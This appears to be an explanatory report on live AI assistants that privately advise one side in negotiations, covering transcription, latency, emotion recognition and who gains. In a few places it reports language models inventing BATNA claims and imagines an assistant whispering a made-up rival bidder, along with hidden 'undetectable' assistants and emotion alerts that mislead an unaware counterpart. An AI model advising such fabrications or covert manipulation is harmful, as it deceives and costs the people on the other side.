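# One-sided AI assistance in live negotiations, and when it becomes manipulation

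## Negotiation terms and how a live AI assistant works

A live assistant is an AI system that follows a conversation as it happens and privately advises one of the people in it. In a negotiation, it turns both sides' speech into text, estimates what the other side will accept, and suggests what to say next, through an earpiece or on a screen. The person it advises is the assisted party. The other person, the counterpart, has no such advice and may not know the assistant exists.

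### The car sale

In a hypothetical sale, a buyer comes to a dealership to look at a used car. The dealer could sell the car to a wholesaler for $14,000, so will accept no less than that. The buyer has found an equally good car elsewhere for $18,000, so will pay no more than that. The salesperson wears an earpiece connected to a live AI assistant, while the buyer has no help.

A party's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement") is what it will do if the talks fail. The dealer's is to sell the car to the wholesaler for $14,000, and the buyer's is to buy the other car for $18,000. These alternatives set each party's reservation value, the worst price it would accept. Any price between $14,000 and $18,000 leaves both sides better off than walking away, and negotiators call that range the bargaining zone. If the other dealership asked only $13,000, the buyer would pay no more than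 that here, so there would be no bargaining zone and the dealer would sell to the wholesaler.

The surplus is the total value a deal creates for both sides, which equals the gap between their reservation values, here $18,000 − $14,000 = $4,000. At a price p, the dealer gains p − $14,000 and the buyer gains $18,000 − p, so the two gains always add up to $4,000. A price of $16,000 gives each side $2,000, while $17,500 gives the dealer $3,500 and the buyer $500. Other terms can increase the surplus. If the dealer adds winter tyres that cost the dealer $200 and are worth $500 to the buyer, the surplus grows by $300. Researchers call bargaining over the split "distributive" and bargaining that adds value "integrative". Most real negotiations involve both.

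Neither side knows the other's reservation value at the start. A salesperson who learned that the buyer would pay up to $18,000 would have little reason to settle at $16,000, so an estimate of the counterpart's limit is the most valuable thing a live assistant could supply.

Anchoring is the influence of an early number on later ones. *ACE* (2024), a language-model system that criticises a user's negotiation messages, teaches it with the example of a car sale. The seller asks $16,000, the user hopes to pay $13,000, and the system recommends a first offer below $10,000. A buyer who expects the two sides to meet in the middle has to open at $10,000 or less, because $13,000 is halfway between $10,000 and $16,000. The system also advises giving a reason for the offer, such as past sale prices.

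### From the microphone to the earpiece

The first step is to capture the sound. On a video call the audio is already in the computer, but on a car lot one small microphone has to pick up two people over the traffic. It may miss a remark the buyer mutters to a spouse two metres away. Even Realities, which makes glasses with a display in the lens, lets the wearer choose between the microphones in the frame and the one in a phone. A deaf customer quoted on the company's product page found the transcript very accurate with an external microphone close to the speaker.

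Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and a separate diarisation model marks who said what. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) presents an in-ear assistant that transcribes speech in pieces of just under a second. Some transcription errors are obvious. GTM Agent Weekly's *A voice agent that answers deal questions on pipeline calls* describes a test in which the language detector mistook waiting-room noise for Korean, and the agent replied in Korean. Plausible errors do more damage in a price negotiation. If the transcript has "sixteen" where the buyer said "seventeen", nothing looks wrong and the salesperson gives away $1,000. If the diarisation model assigns the buyer's "I could do seventeen" to the salesperson, the transcript shows the wrong side making a concession.

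The assistant uses the transcript to track offers and promises and to estimate the counterpart's limits. Offers are the firmest evidence, because a buyer who offers $15,500 will pay at least that much. Refusals and stated budgets are weaker evidence. A buyer may refuse $17,000 as a bluff, and a used-car sale simulated by Žust, Grobelnik and colleagues in *Towards AI-Powered Real-Time Negotiation Agent* shows the problem with budgets, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The seller wants more than $5,000, the buyer mentions a budget of around $4,500, and they settle on $5,100 with a free oil change. Software that treated the budget as the buyer's reservation value would have told the seller that no deal was possible. Overestimating the limit can also lose money. If the assistant puts the buyer's limit at $19,000 in the earlier car sale and advises holding at $18,500, the buyer leaves and the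 whole $4,000 is lost.

How much of the conversation an assistant retains can also limit its usefulness. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce, built SalesCopilot, a tool that answers customers' product questions during insurance sales calls using the last 60 seconds of transcript. That is enough for a question about a deductible, but it would leave out an offer made five minutes earlier. Some assistants also estimate the counterpart's emotions from voice, face or words, though these estimates may be inaccurate.

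The next step is choosing a tactic, which for a language model depends largely on what goes into the prompt. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes one such prompt for AI negotiators. At every turn, the program combines the full dialogue, the latest offer, an instruction for the current phase and, optionally, information about the opponent. In early turns, the instruction is to discuss what matters. From the sixth turn, if no complete offer is pending, the instruction is to propose a whole deal.

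A model can have all of this and still choose badly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared how humans and several small OpenAI models of the time bargained. Active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of the human strategies and under 5% of the models'. Some models also made up BATNA claims, o4-mini most of all. In the car sale, the assistant would be doing this if it whispered a suggestion to mention another customer coming at four o'clock with $17,500 when no such customer existed.

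The assistant then has to word the suggestion so that a person can use it mid-sentence. SalesCopilot writes two to four sentences, which suits someone reading a dashboard during a phone call. Chen and colleagues limited their assistant to one to three words because the wearer has to take in the whisper while someone else is talking. A suggestion that short can leave out a condition that changes the offer, such as "if they pay today" in "offer sixteen-five if they pay today".

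Spoken prompts leave the eyes free but compete with the buyer's voice. Text in a lens is silent, but *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, notes that the small display makes it essential to rank prompts and keep them short. The assistant also needs a rule for when to stay silent. In tests on synthetic dialogues, about three quarters of the turns the in-ear system picked for a prompt were the right ones, and about nine in ten were within one turn of the right one. Without a record of earlier prompts, the part that picks the turn tried to interrupt two to three times as often. Even a well-timed prompt can be useless. One owner of the Even Realities glasses was chatting about a child's dinosaur costume when a fact-check appeared, explaining that humans cannot turn into dinosaurs.

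Finally, the salesperson says the line, changes it or ignores it. This is the only check on earlier mistakes, and the salesperson has a second or two to make it while the buyer waits. A salesperson who knows the car will notice a wrong mileage figure, but a wrong estimate of the buyer's limit is much harder to notice because the salesperson has no better estimate to compare it with.

### Why response time limits the choice of model

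Advice on a price is useful only if it arrives before the salesperson has to answer. SalesCopilot took an average of 2.8 seconds over 20 test questions: 0.7 to detect the question, 0.8 to search the database and 1.3 to write the answer. That total excludes speech recognition, which is set to wait for 1.5 seconds of silence before marking the end of an utterance, so the wait on a real call could exceed four seconds. That would be a long pause after a buyer asks "would you take sixteen?", but for looking up facts it is still much faster than searching the same database by hand, which took sales staff 25 to 65 seconds.

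Each additional signal the assistant analyses adds to the delay. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an assistant that also analyses where the user is looking. A speech-only exchange with its model usually took under two seconds, but when gaze was included, advice became available an average of 4.1 seconds after the eye movement.

Stronger models often take longer to answer because they work through more intermediate reasoning first. Larger models also run more slowly. Chen and colleagues ran two models on an Apple M2 chip. The smaller read about 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and the larger wrote about 14. But when a model of the smaller size wrote the whispers instead of the larger one, their average score for relevance and usefulness fell from 3.68 to 3.39 out of 5. A still stronger model would probably give better advice but take longer to give it.

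Chen and colleagues measured how the wait affects a conversation. Fifteen people read a passage and then answered questions about it aloud, first without help and then, in random order, with the in-ear assistant and with GPT-4o in a browser. Without help, they began to answer after 3.3 seconds on average and got 37% right. With the in-ear assistant, they took 4.9 seconds and got 87% right. With GPT-4o, they got 89% right but took 13.4 seconds, and they rated it far more disruptive than the in-ear assistant (4.7 against 2.4 on a five-point scale). They spent most of those 13.4 seconds noticing that they needed help, asking for it, and reading the reply. The study tested recall rather than bargaining and had only 15 participants, but a gap of more than eight seconds is hard to attribute to chance.

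Designers save time in several ways. The in-ear system runs a small model continuously to pick the moment and calls a model eight times larger only when there is something to say. SocialMind, a system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), reuses stored suggestions or starts generating before the speaker has finished. A suggestion started early may miss a condition at the end of the sentence, as when "I could go to seventeen" is followed by "if you replace the brakes". Othello, a New York company that sells live guidance for sales calls, trains its own models for the purpose. According to AlleyWatch's *Othello Raises $8M to Close the Gap* (2026), its prompts appear in under half a second. Its chief executive, Jared Zelman, argues there that a late, wrong or generic suggestion hurts the salesperson.

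### The 2019 negotiation coach

Systems that give live negotiation advice predate today's language models. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that monitored typed messages between a buyer and a seller and recommended tactics to the seller before each reply. It used the dialogue so far and the listing, including the type of product, to choose its recommendations. It learned from 1,740 mock negotiations over real Craigslist advertisements.

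The system worked in four stages. Detectors first labelled each message with tactics from a fixed list, such as describing the product, proposing a price, offering free delivery, using hedge words or mentioning family. Some detectors were classifiers trained on 200 hand-labelled dialogues, and others were word lists. A recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one item at a time, then predicted which tactics a human seller would likely use next.

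Since human sellers often choose poorly, the third stage filtered those predictions. Zhou and colleagues had trained a classifier to tell the most successful 22% of negotiations from the least successful 22%, using counts of each side's tactics before and after the first price proposal. It was right 83% of the time on dialogues not used in training. For each candidate tactic, the program added one to that tactic's count, recomputed the chance of success, and kept the tactic if the chance rose. The fourth stage turned the result into a hand-written instruction, often with an example sentence from a similar past dialogue.

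The classifier's weights link informal talk to better results for the seller before the first price is named and worse results afterwards. They link negative sentiment ("sadly I simply cannot go under 500 dollars") to better results only after the first price. These are correlations in old dialogues. The weight on letting the buyer name a price first is hard to interpret. It is negative, which would normally count against waiting, but the paper treats it as a reason to wait. *ACE* recommends making the first offer, so the two systems would give a salesperson opposite advice.

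For the test, Zhou and colleagues paired online workers as buyers and sellers. One group of sellers had no help, one read a box of general tips at the start, and one received live recommendations. The measure was the sale-to-list ratio:

r = (sale price − buyer's target price) / (listed price − buyer's target price)

A ratio of 0 means the buyer paid the target price, and a ratio of 1 means the buyer paid the full listed price. Each condition had 100 dialogues.

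| Condition | Average ratio | Reached agreement | Price proposals per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 0.22 | 66% | 1.32 |
| Tips at the start | 0.19 | 51% | 1.08 |
| Live recommendations | 0.35 | 83% | 1.93 |

The paper reports the rise from 0.22 to 0.35 as a 59% increase in profit, but that percentage is the gain in the ratio, and the effect on the price is smaller. One of the test listings was a 2006 Toyota 4Runner at $14,500, with a buyer's target of $8,700. For that truck, a ratio of 0.22 means a price of about $9,980 and a ratio of 0.35 means about $10,730, so the buyer pays about $750 more. In the dialogues printed in the paper, the seller without help sold the truck for $8,700, while the seller with live advice turned down three offers and got $10,750.

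Sellers given the tips did worse than sellers given no help, apparently because they applied the tips at the wrong moments. The classifier scored 51% of their uses of the recommended tactics as unhelpful, against 38% for sellers with live advice. This is the study's best evidence that live advice is valuable because of its timing. However, each condition ran as its own batch of assignments, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the coaching. The workers were also not trading a real truck, and some sellers cut the price sharply to finish quickly, so the researchers removed the shortest dialogues.

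### What language models changed

The 2019 system could recommend only what was on its list, for six kinds of product, in typed chat. A language model can give advice without a list or labelled dialogues. Žust and colleagues combined OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser, with GPT-4o. Their system could describe the counterpart's apparent aims in ordinary words and advise on a car or an apartment without retraining. It gave advice when a user pressed a button, and it worked from an uploaded video that a user had split into speaking turns by hand. They did not test whether the advice improved anyone's deal.

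The older system ran every recommendation through a model of which tactics had been associated with higher prices. A general language model lacks that step. Its advice reads well, but nobody knows whether it raises the price unless somebody tests it. Because the older system chose from a fixed menu, it also could not invent a rival bidder. It could still prompt sellers to say something false, though. One of its general tips told sellers they could refuse a low offer by saying "my wife/husband won't let me go that low", whether or not they were married.

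### Advisor, coach and delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. An advisor proposes a move and the user decides whether to make it. A coach criticises the user's proposed move before the user acts. A delegate makes the moves itself while the user watches. The same model can fill all three roles, as it did in the paper's online bargaining experiment with 243 people, and changing only the role can change the result.

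In the car sale, an advisor whispers "hold at seventeen". A coach would first need to hear what the salesperson had in mind, which is awkward to say with the buyer a metre away. Five participants in the in-ear study tried asking GPT-4o questions aloud during the conversation, and participants complained that other people could hear them. A delegate would bargain with the buyer directly, by text or telephone, and the salesperson would read the result. Live help in a face-to-face negotiation therefore nearly always comes from an advisor. The 2019 "coach" and most products sold as coaching are advisors, despite their names.

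### What is on sale in 2026

Sellers' descriptions of their products are evidence of little beyond what the sellers promise. The simplest live assistants are meeting add-ons, such as PitchKitchen's *LIVE AI Coach*, which is listed on Zoom's marketplace and sends private messages to one participant during a call. PitchKitchen promises that its "Negotiation Mode" will build rapport through mirroring (repeating the other person's words) and labelling (naming their apparent feeling). One hour a week is free, and 40 hours a week costs $15.99 a month.

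Tools for sales calls are more specialised. Othello's desktop program never appears as a participant in the call, and the company says it has more than 50 large customers, including Microsoft, Capital One and Lyft. *Convo real-time sales assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a product that monitors calls for buying signals and objections, suggests replies, and brings up what the same customer said in earlier conversations. If a buyer mentioned a deadline last month, the salesperson would see it on screen during the next call. Nomi promises to show sales staff what to say, what to ask and how to close, and its launch page lists giving in too early on price among the mistakes it prevents. SourceForge lists Cluely, an assistant for meetings and sales calls, as "undetectable", with an overlay that nobody else on the call can see.

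For in-person conversations, the hardware is ahead of the negotiation software. Cervantes (2026), in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio*, tried a pair that look like ordinary earbuds and translate live speech in 54 languages. They already send speech to a language system and play its response in the wearer's ear, though they do not coach. Loeffler (2026), in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face*, argues that earbuds suit a conversational assistant better than glasses do, partly because people have stopped noticing earbuds.

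Smart glasses come closer to the car sale example. The Even Realities G2 has no camera or speaker. During a conversation, it shows a live transcript, suggested answers and recommended actions that only the wearer can see. The wearer can load up to 5,000 characters of notes beforehand, enough for a car's service history and a price floor of $14,000. Romero (2026) reported on October 26, in *Major Even Realities G2 smart glasses update adds Conversate 'Pro Mode'*, that an update had added a mode that fits the prompts to the wearer's role and point of view. Larger companies are following with general-purpose glasses. Schenck (2026), in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*, puts the price of the first glasses from Google, Samsung and their eyewear partners, on pre-order in November, at $400 or more.

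## Reading the other person's emotions

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotions from signals such as voice, face or words (the EU AI Act's legal definition is narrower). Suppose the salesperson in the car sale asks for $17,500 and the buyer answers quickly, in a higher voice than before, "I'd have to think about that." The live assistant whispers "anxious". That word helps the salesperson negotiate the price only if the buyer sounded anxious, is anxious, and is anxious for a reason connected to the most they would pay. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

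A buyer who sounds anxious may simply talk fast, or may be anxious about something else, such as being late to collect a child from school. Even if the buyer is anxious about the car, correctly detecting that anxiety doesn't tell the salesperson which tactic to use. The buyer may fear losing the car, which suggests that the salesperson could hold out for more, or may fear spending too much, which suggests that $17,500 is already close to the limit.

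*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of social media posts, distinguishes between what a person feels, what they try to share of it, and what readers perceive. Most emotion datasets in language research are meant to capture the expressed emotion, but the labels often come from readers, who cannot check what the author felt.

### From voice, face and words to a label

A voice carries pitch, loudness, speed and tone as well as words. Older emotion-recognition systems measured a fixed list of these features, while most current ones use a neural network that learns its own features from large amounts of speech. If a system also uses a transcript, any errors in it carry over into the emotion estimate.

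In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), Jing and Laban scored voice and words on the same three scales: valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (roughly, how much in control the person seems). Their program scored the words by looking up each one in a list of human ratings and averaging the results. Averaging ignores word order, so "not happy" can still score as fairly positive. A neural network trained on podcasts scored the voice directly from the sound.

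Software judges arousal (how calm or agitated a speaker seems) better from voice, and valence (how negative or positive the speaker seems) better from words. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared software's emotion ratings of unscripted monologues with those of human observers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For arousal, a voice model scored 0.48 and the text models 0.11. For valence, the voice model scored 0.42 and the better text model 0.64. An assistant that works only from a transcript will therefore be poor at judging whether a buyer sounds agitated.

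Many systems that read faces start from the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression into "action units", the movements of particular muscles. The network in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* measured 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face, in one frame from each second of video. Glasses without a camera, such as the Even Realities G2, cannot read faces.

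Newer models take in all these signals together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UEmo-D1*, trained one that receives sound, video, words and a lettered list of emotions, and returns a single letter. A tired buyer will therefore get some other label if "tired" is not on the list. Wu and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested did better when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. Emotion reading may therefore avoid the trade-off between speed and quality that affects advice on price.

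### Where the training labels come from

To make training data, researchers usually ask people to watch or listen to a clip and pick an emotion from a list. Many of the clips are acted. The MELD dataset comes from the sitcom *Friends*, and eNTERFACE'05 consists of sentences written to express a particular emotion.

The people who label the clips often disagree. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four datasets, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. They found strong agreement in only 35% of cases, mostly on "neutral". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.43 on MELD to 0.14 on another *Friends* dataset that uses subtler labels such as "peaceful" and "powerful".

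Many of the disputed utterances had an unclear purpose and no openly emotional words. A buyer trying to hide a price limit is likely to talk in much the same way.

### What a confidence score means

A model like UEmo-D1 gives each option on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

Here z(i) is the raw score for option i, the sum runs over every option on the list, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If "anxious", "neutral" and "angry" score 2, 1 and 0, "anxious" gets 67% at a temperature of 1 but 51% at a temperature of 2. The percentage is therefore meaningful only if somebody has checked it against results.

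A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it gives readings 67% confidence, about 67% of them should match the human label. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On conversational tests, UEmo-D1's average gap was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 12.4 to 32.7 for eight other models. Calibration can also worsen while accuracy barely changes. Two extra rounds of training lowered UEmo-D1's accuracy across all its tests by one point but tripled its calibration error.

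Some systems instead prompt a language model to state its confidence. Dietrich (2026), in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 535 recordings of German actors. Gemini's average stated confidence was 0.82, but its answers matched the intended emotion only 30% of the time. Part of the gap arose because Gemini's answers were free-form, while the dataset had seven fixed labels. That doesn't explain the results for boredom, which Dietrich could easily hear. Gemini's answers matched the label on 12% of those recordings, with an average confidence of 0.81.

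A salesperson who sees "anxious, 82%" cannot tell whether the number is well calibrated. Even if it is, it means only that the label matches human labellers' choices 82% of the time on similar recordings. It is not the probability that the buyer feels anxious, let alone that the buyer would pay more.

### Accuracy on ordinary speech

AI recognizes emotions much less accurately when speech isn't theatrical. Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's GPT-audio and got up to 91% accuracy on eNTERFACE'05's emotional sentences but only 54% to 61% on MELD. A program that always answered "neutral" would get about 48% on MELD, because that share of its utterances is neutral.

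Newer models do somewhat better. On the three test sets that Wu and colleagues class as conversational, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 67.8%, and UEmo-D1 scored 77.6%. UEmo-D1 would probably be less accurate on a car lot, because the test sets include online monologues and clips by actors, and the model had trained on other material from the same collections.

Average scores also hide poor performance on the emotions a negotiator would care about most. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues gave MELD transcripts to four language models, F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.72 for "neutral" but 0.25 to 0.33 for "fear", the nearest label to "anxious". (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms.) On a dataset of everyday dialogues, the models mislabeled around half of the utterances containing negations such as "not" or "don't", which are common in haggling.

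Many of these errors are disputable. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues accepted any emotion that at least one person had chosen, accuracy on MELD rose to between 79% and 93%, depending on the model. That is a fairer test of whether a label is plausible, but it does not help a salesperson much, because "anxious" and "annoyed" may both be plausible readings of the same sentence and call for different replies.

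Giving a model more signals does not reliably help it read emotions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, tested three small open models on two datasets. Adding the speaker's voice to the transcript raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, though two of the gains were too small to rule out chance. Adding only video to the transcript raised accuracy in just two. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that combining channels was not clearly better than using the best single one.

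Kim and colleagues then replaced the sound and video with clips from unrelated conversations. The best of the three models changed 19% of its MELD answers, although the original recordings had improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point. An assistant used on a car lot could similarly misread the other person's emotions if it picked up another customer's voice.

Voice and words can also conflict within a single sentence. In Jing and Laban's tests, the odds that GPT-audio made an error rose by 15% to 25% for each standard deviation of mismatch between the two. In Dietrich's study, a model that used only the voice labelled a German politician's remark "That is truly embarrassing" as happy. Politeness could produce similar conflicts in a negotiation, as when a buyer says "that's very reasonable" while sounding annoyed.

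Accuracy also varies from person to person. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) tested its models on speakers left out of training, and the results differed widely between pairs of speakers. Accent affects the transcript that the emotion estimate depends on. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had average transcription error rates of 8% for American speakers and 10% for Indian speakers in quiet conditions. With other voices in the background, the rates rose to 24% and 38%.

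People are also poor at reading emotions. *Reading Your Counterpart* (Elfenbein, Foo et al., 2007) reports that 34 observers identified the intended emotion in photographs of posed faces 50% of the time, choosing from seven options. It also notes that people judge expressions more accurately within their own cultural group. *AttuneBench* (2026) tested a harder task, predicting the emotions people reported feeling in a conversation. Three human judges had F1 scores between 0.168 and 0.192, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.141. The humans judged only seven conversations and the model 200, so the gap may not be real, but all the scores are low.

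### Whether expressions reveal feelings

Research in the early 1970s, notably by Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard, found that people in different cultures could recognise basic emotions in faces more often than chance would predict. Many took this to mean that each basic emotion has its own universal expression. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues rejected the idea that facial movements reliably signal emotion. They warned that software may detect the movements but not their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). Barrett considers it futile to judge someone's emotional state from the face alone, according to an article from Northeastern University, where she works.

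Some later studies support the review. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined the faces in photographs of actors portraying detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions.

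On the other side, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the feelings people reported. A third position, appraisal theory, holds that particular judgements, such as whether an event is new or unpleasant, produce parts of an expression. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe a version in which observers infer those judgements first and then name an emotion. If so, a live assistant may do better to output "the buyer didn't expect that price" than "surprised". Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say the question is still open.

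These results conflict less than they appear to. A link between facial expressions and feelings can show up across tens of thousands of videos and still be too weak to reveal what one buyer feels. People reacting to a video also have less reason to hide their feelings than a buyer with money at stake.

El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether voice and words reveal what speakers feel, using 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own emotions afterwards. On arousal, a voice model's ratings agreed with observers' ratings at 0.48 but with the speakers' own at 0.03. The best agreement between any model and the speakers on valence was 0.34. Human observers did no better, agreeing with the speakers at −0.04 on arousal and 0.30 on valence. A person who sounds calm may be agitated, and neither software nor a human listener could reliably tell.

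One language model did reach 0.8 agreement on valence for the monologues that mattered most to the speaker personally. Buying a car may well matter to the buyer, but these speakers talked for about two minutes each about their own experiences, while a buyer may say only "I'd have to think about that". Agreement on arousal, which is closer to what an "anxious" alert has to detect, stayed unreliable.

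### Whether reading emotions earns more

Elfenbein and colleagues tested whether people who read faces well get better deals. They paired 164 business students in Singapore to negotiate the sale of industrial light bulbs. The pairs had to agree on price, delivery, installation and payment time, and could create extra value if each side gave way on the issues it cared about less. Two weeks later, each student named the emotions in 42 photographs of posed faces.

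Pairs whose seller did well on the photograph test created more joint value (a standardised effect of 0.30, p < 0.01). Those sellers also took a somewhat larger share (0.22, p = 0.06). The buyer's skill made no significant difference to either result. Multiplying the reported averages gives about $126,000 in points for the skilled sellers and $110,000 for the others, while buyers got about $114,000 either way. The skilled sellers therefore seem to have created extra value and kept it, without leaving buyers worse off. In a negotiation over price alone, such as for a car, any gain for the seller comes from the buyer.

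The study is modest evidence because it did not vary people's skill at reading faces, so skilled sellers may have differed in other ways. Across all 164 students, the correlation between test score and points was also only 0.06. Elfenbein and colleagues also combined 18 earlier studies of emotion recognition and performance at work, with 1,232 participants. The average correlation was 0.20, but most of those studies relied on ratings by supervisors, patients or colleagues, who may simply like perceptive people.

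Being perceptive may also benefit the other side. *Emotional intelligence and counterpart mood induction in a negotiation* found that negotiators who understood emotions well left their counterparts more satisfied. *The effects of emotion recognition training on interpersonal effectiveness* (Schlegel, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which some pairs of students had brief training in recognising emotions and others had a lesson on cloud types. The pairs trained to recognise emotions reached more equal deals. But both people in those pairs had the training, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one side gets help.

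Expressed emotions also affect what the other side does. In one computer-based experiment, 87 participants received angry or happy messages from a simulated opponent. They conceded more in response to anger about their behaviour in the negotiation than to happiness, but less in response to anger at them personally. An alert that shows only "angry" omits the target of the anger, which determined the effect. A buyer also has a reason to fake anger, because it can win concessions. If the buyer is faking, an assistant that correctly detects an angry voice would mislead the salesperson about what the buyer feels.

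In all these studies, people judged the other person's emotions themselves or the messages made the emotion plain. None of the studies gave a negotiator an AI's estimate, with its errors and delay, so they cannot show that an assistant's alerts would raise the price of a car.

### How often an "anxious" alert is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose an assistant checks for anxiety at 1,000 moments across many sales. In this example, which uses invented rates, the buyer is anxious at 10% of those moments (the base rate). The assistant raises an alert at 70% of the anxious moments (the hit rate) and at 15% of the others (the false-alarm rate).

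| | Anxious | Not anxious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| No alert | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alert is right is:

(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.07 / 0.205 ≈ 34%

About two in three alerts are wrong because most moments are calm, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. The seller could still truthfully advertise 83.5% accuracy, since the assistant classifies 835 of the 1,000 moments correctly, but an assistant that never raised an alert would be 90% accurate.

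If buyers were anxious 40% of the time, 76% of alerts would be right. If the rate of anxiety stayed at 10% but the false-alarm rate fell to 5%, 61% of alerts would be right. A salesperson therefore needs to know how common anxiety is among these buyers. A test on sitcom dialogue can't measure that.

Whether an anxious buyer might pay more also depends on why they are anxious. If half of the anxious buyers fear losing the car and the rest are anxious about something else, only 17% of the original alerts would point to a buyer who might pay more to avoid losing it. Repeated alerts do not fix this problem. If the assistant mistakes a buyer's normal fast speech for anxiety, it will probably do so all afternoon, so five alerts will be little better evidence than one.

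A wrong alert can still cost the buyer money. Suppose the salesperson is ready to settle at $16,000 but holds at $17,500 after hearing an alert that the buyer is anxious. The buyer is actually calm, but pays $17,500 because the other car costs $18,000, and so loses $1,500 because of the mistake. The salesperson can't tell from the sale why the buyer accepted the price, so they conclude that the alert was right and will probably trust the next one more.

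If the buyer leaves in irritation instead, each side loses the $2,000 it would have gained at $16,000. The assistant may also make a calm buyer anxious by suggesting a line meant for an anxious person, such as "I can't promise it'll still be here tomorrow". These harms may be more common for people whose accent or manner of speaking the software handles badly. The buyer could correct the alert by saying "I'm just late for work", but has no reason to without knowing that the assistant exists.

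## Who gains when one side, both sides or a mediator has AI

A negotiator who gets a better deal with AI may have made the deal more valuable for both sides, or may have taken money from the other side. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI models, measures the first effect, creating value, by the size of the surplus and the second, claiming value, by each side's share of it.

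### A larger surplus or a larger share

Suppose, without AI, the salesperson and the buyer in the car sale would settle at $16,000 and split the $4,000 surplus evenly. A live assistant could change that result in several ways.

| | Price | Dealer's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $16,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Higher price | $17,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
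| Winter tyres added, gain shared | $16,350 | $2,150 | $2,150 | $4,300 |
| Winter tyres added, higher price | $17,350 | $3,150 | $1,150 | $4,300 |

Raising the price moves $1,000 from the buyer to the dealer and adds no surplus. Adding the tyres creates $300 of surplus, after the dealer's $200 cost. In the last row, the assistant does both, and the total surplus is larger than it was without AI, but the buyer is $850 worse off.

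If S is the surplus and s is the dealer's share, the dealer gains s × S and the buyer gains (1 − s) × S. With the tyres included, S is $4,300, so the buyer gains more than the original $2,000 only if the dealer's share is below 53.5%. The tyres increase the surplus by 7.5%, but a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the dealer's share cancels the buyer's benefit from them.

An assistant can also create value by securing a deal that would otherwise have failed. The 2019 coach raised both the prices sellers got and the share of talks that ended in agreement, so some buyers probably paid more, while others got a deal they would have missed.

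### When only one side has AI

Rana (2025), in *When AI Joins the Table*, compared AI help for one side, both sides and neither. In the study, 120 senior executives on negotiation courses played law firms bargaining over a collection of specialised law books, with several issues the two sides could trade against each other. Those with AI used a language model during an hour of preparation and could consult it again in one three-minute break. The buyer's result was 48.2% better than the seller's when only the buyer had AI, and the seller's was 40.6% better than the buyer's when only the seller had it.

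If those percentages compare the two sides' gains, a seller with AI took 1.406 / 2.406, or about 58%, of the surplus. In the car sale, that would mean a price of about $16,340 instead of $16,000. But such a comparison doesn't show whether the side without AI did worse than it would have if neither side had AI. A buyer left with 42% of the surplus would do as well as under the even split only if AI also enlarged the surplus by about 20%, to $4,800. Each condition had just 15 negotiations. Because the executives had no AI while they were talking, the study is better evidence about preparing with AI than about getting its advice during a negotiation.

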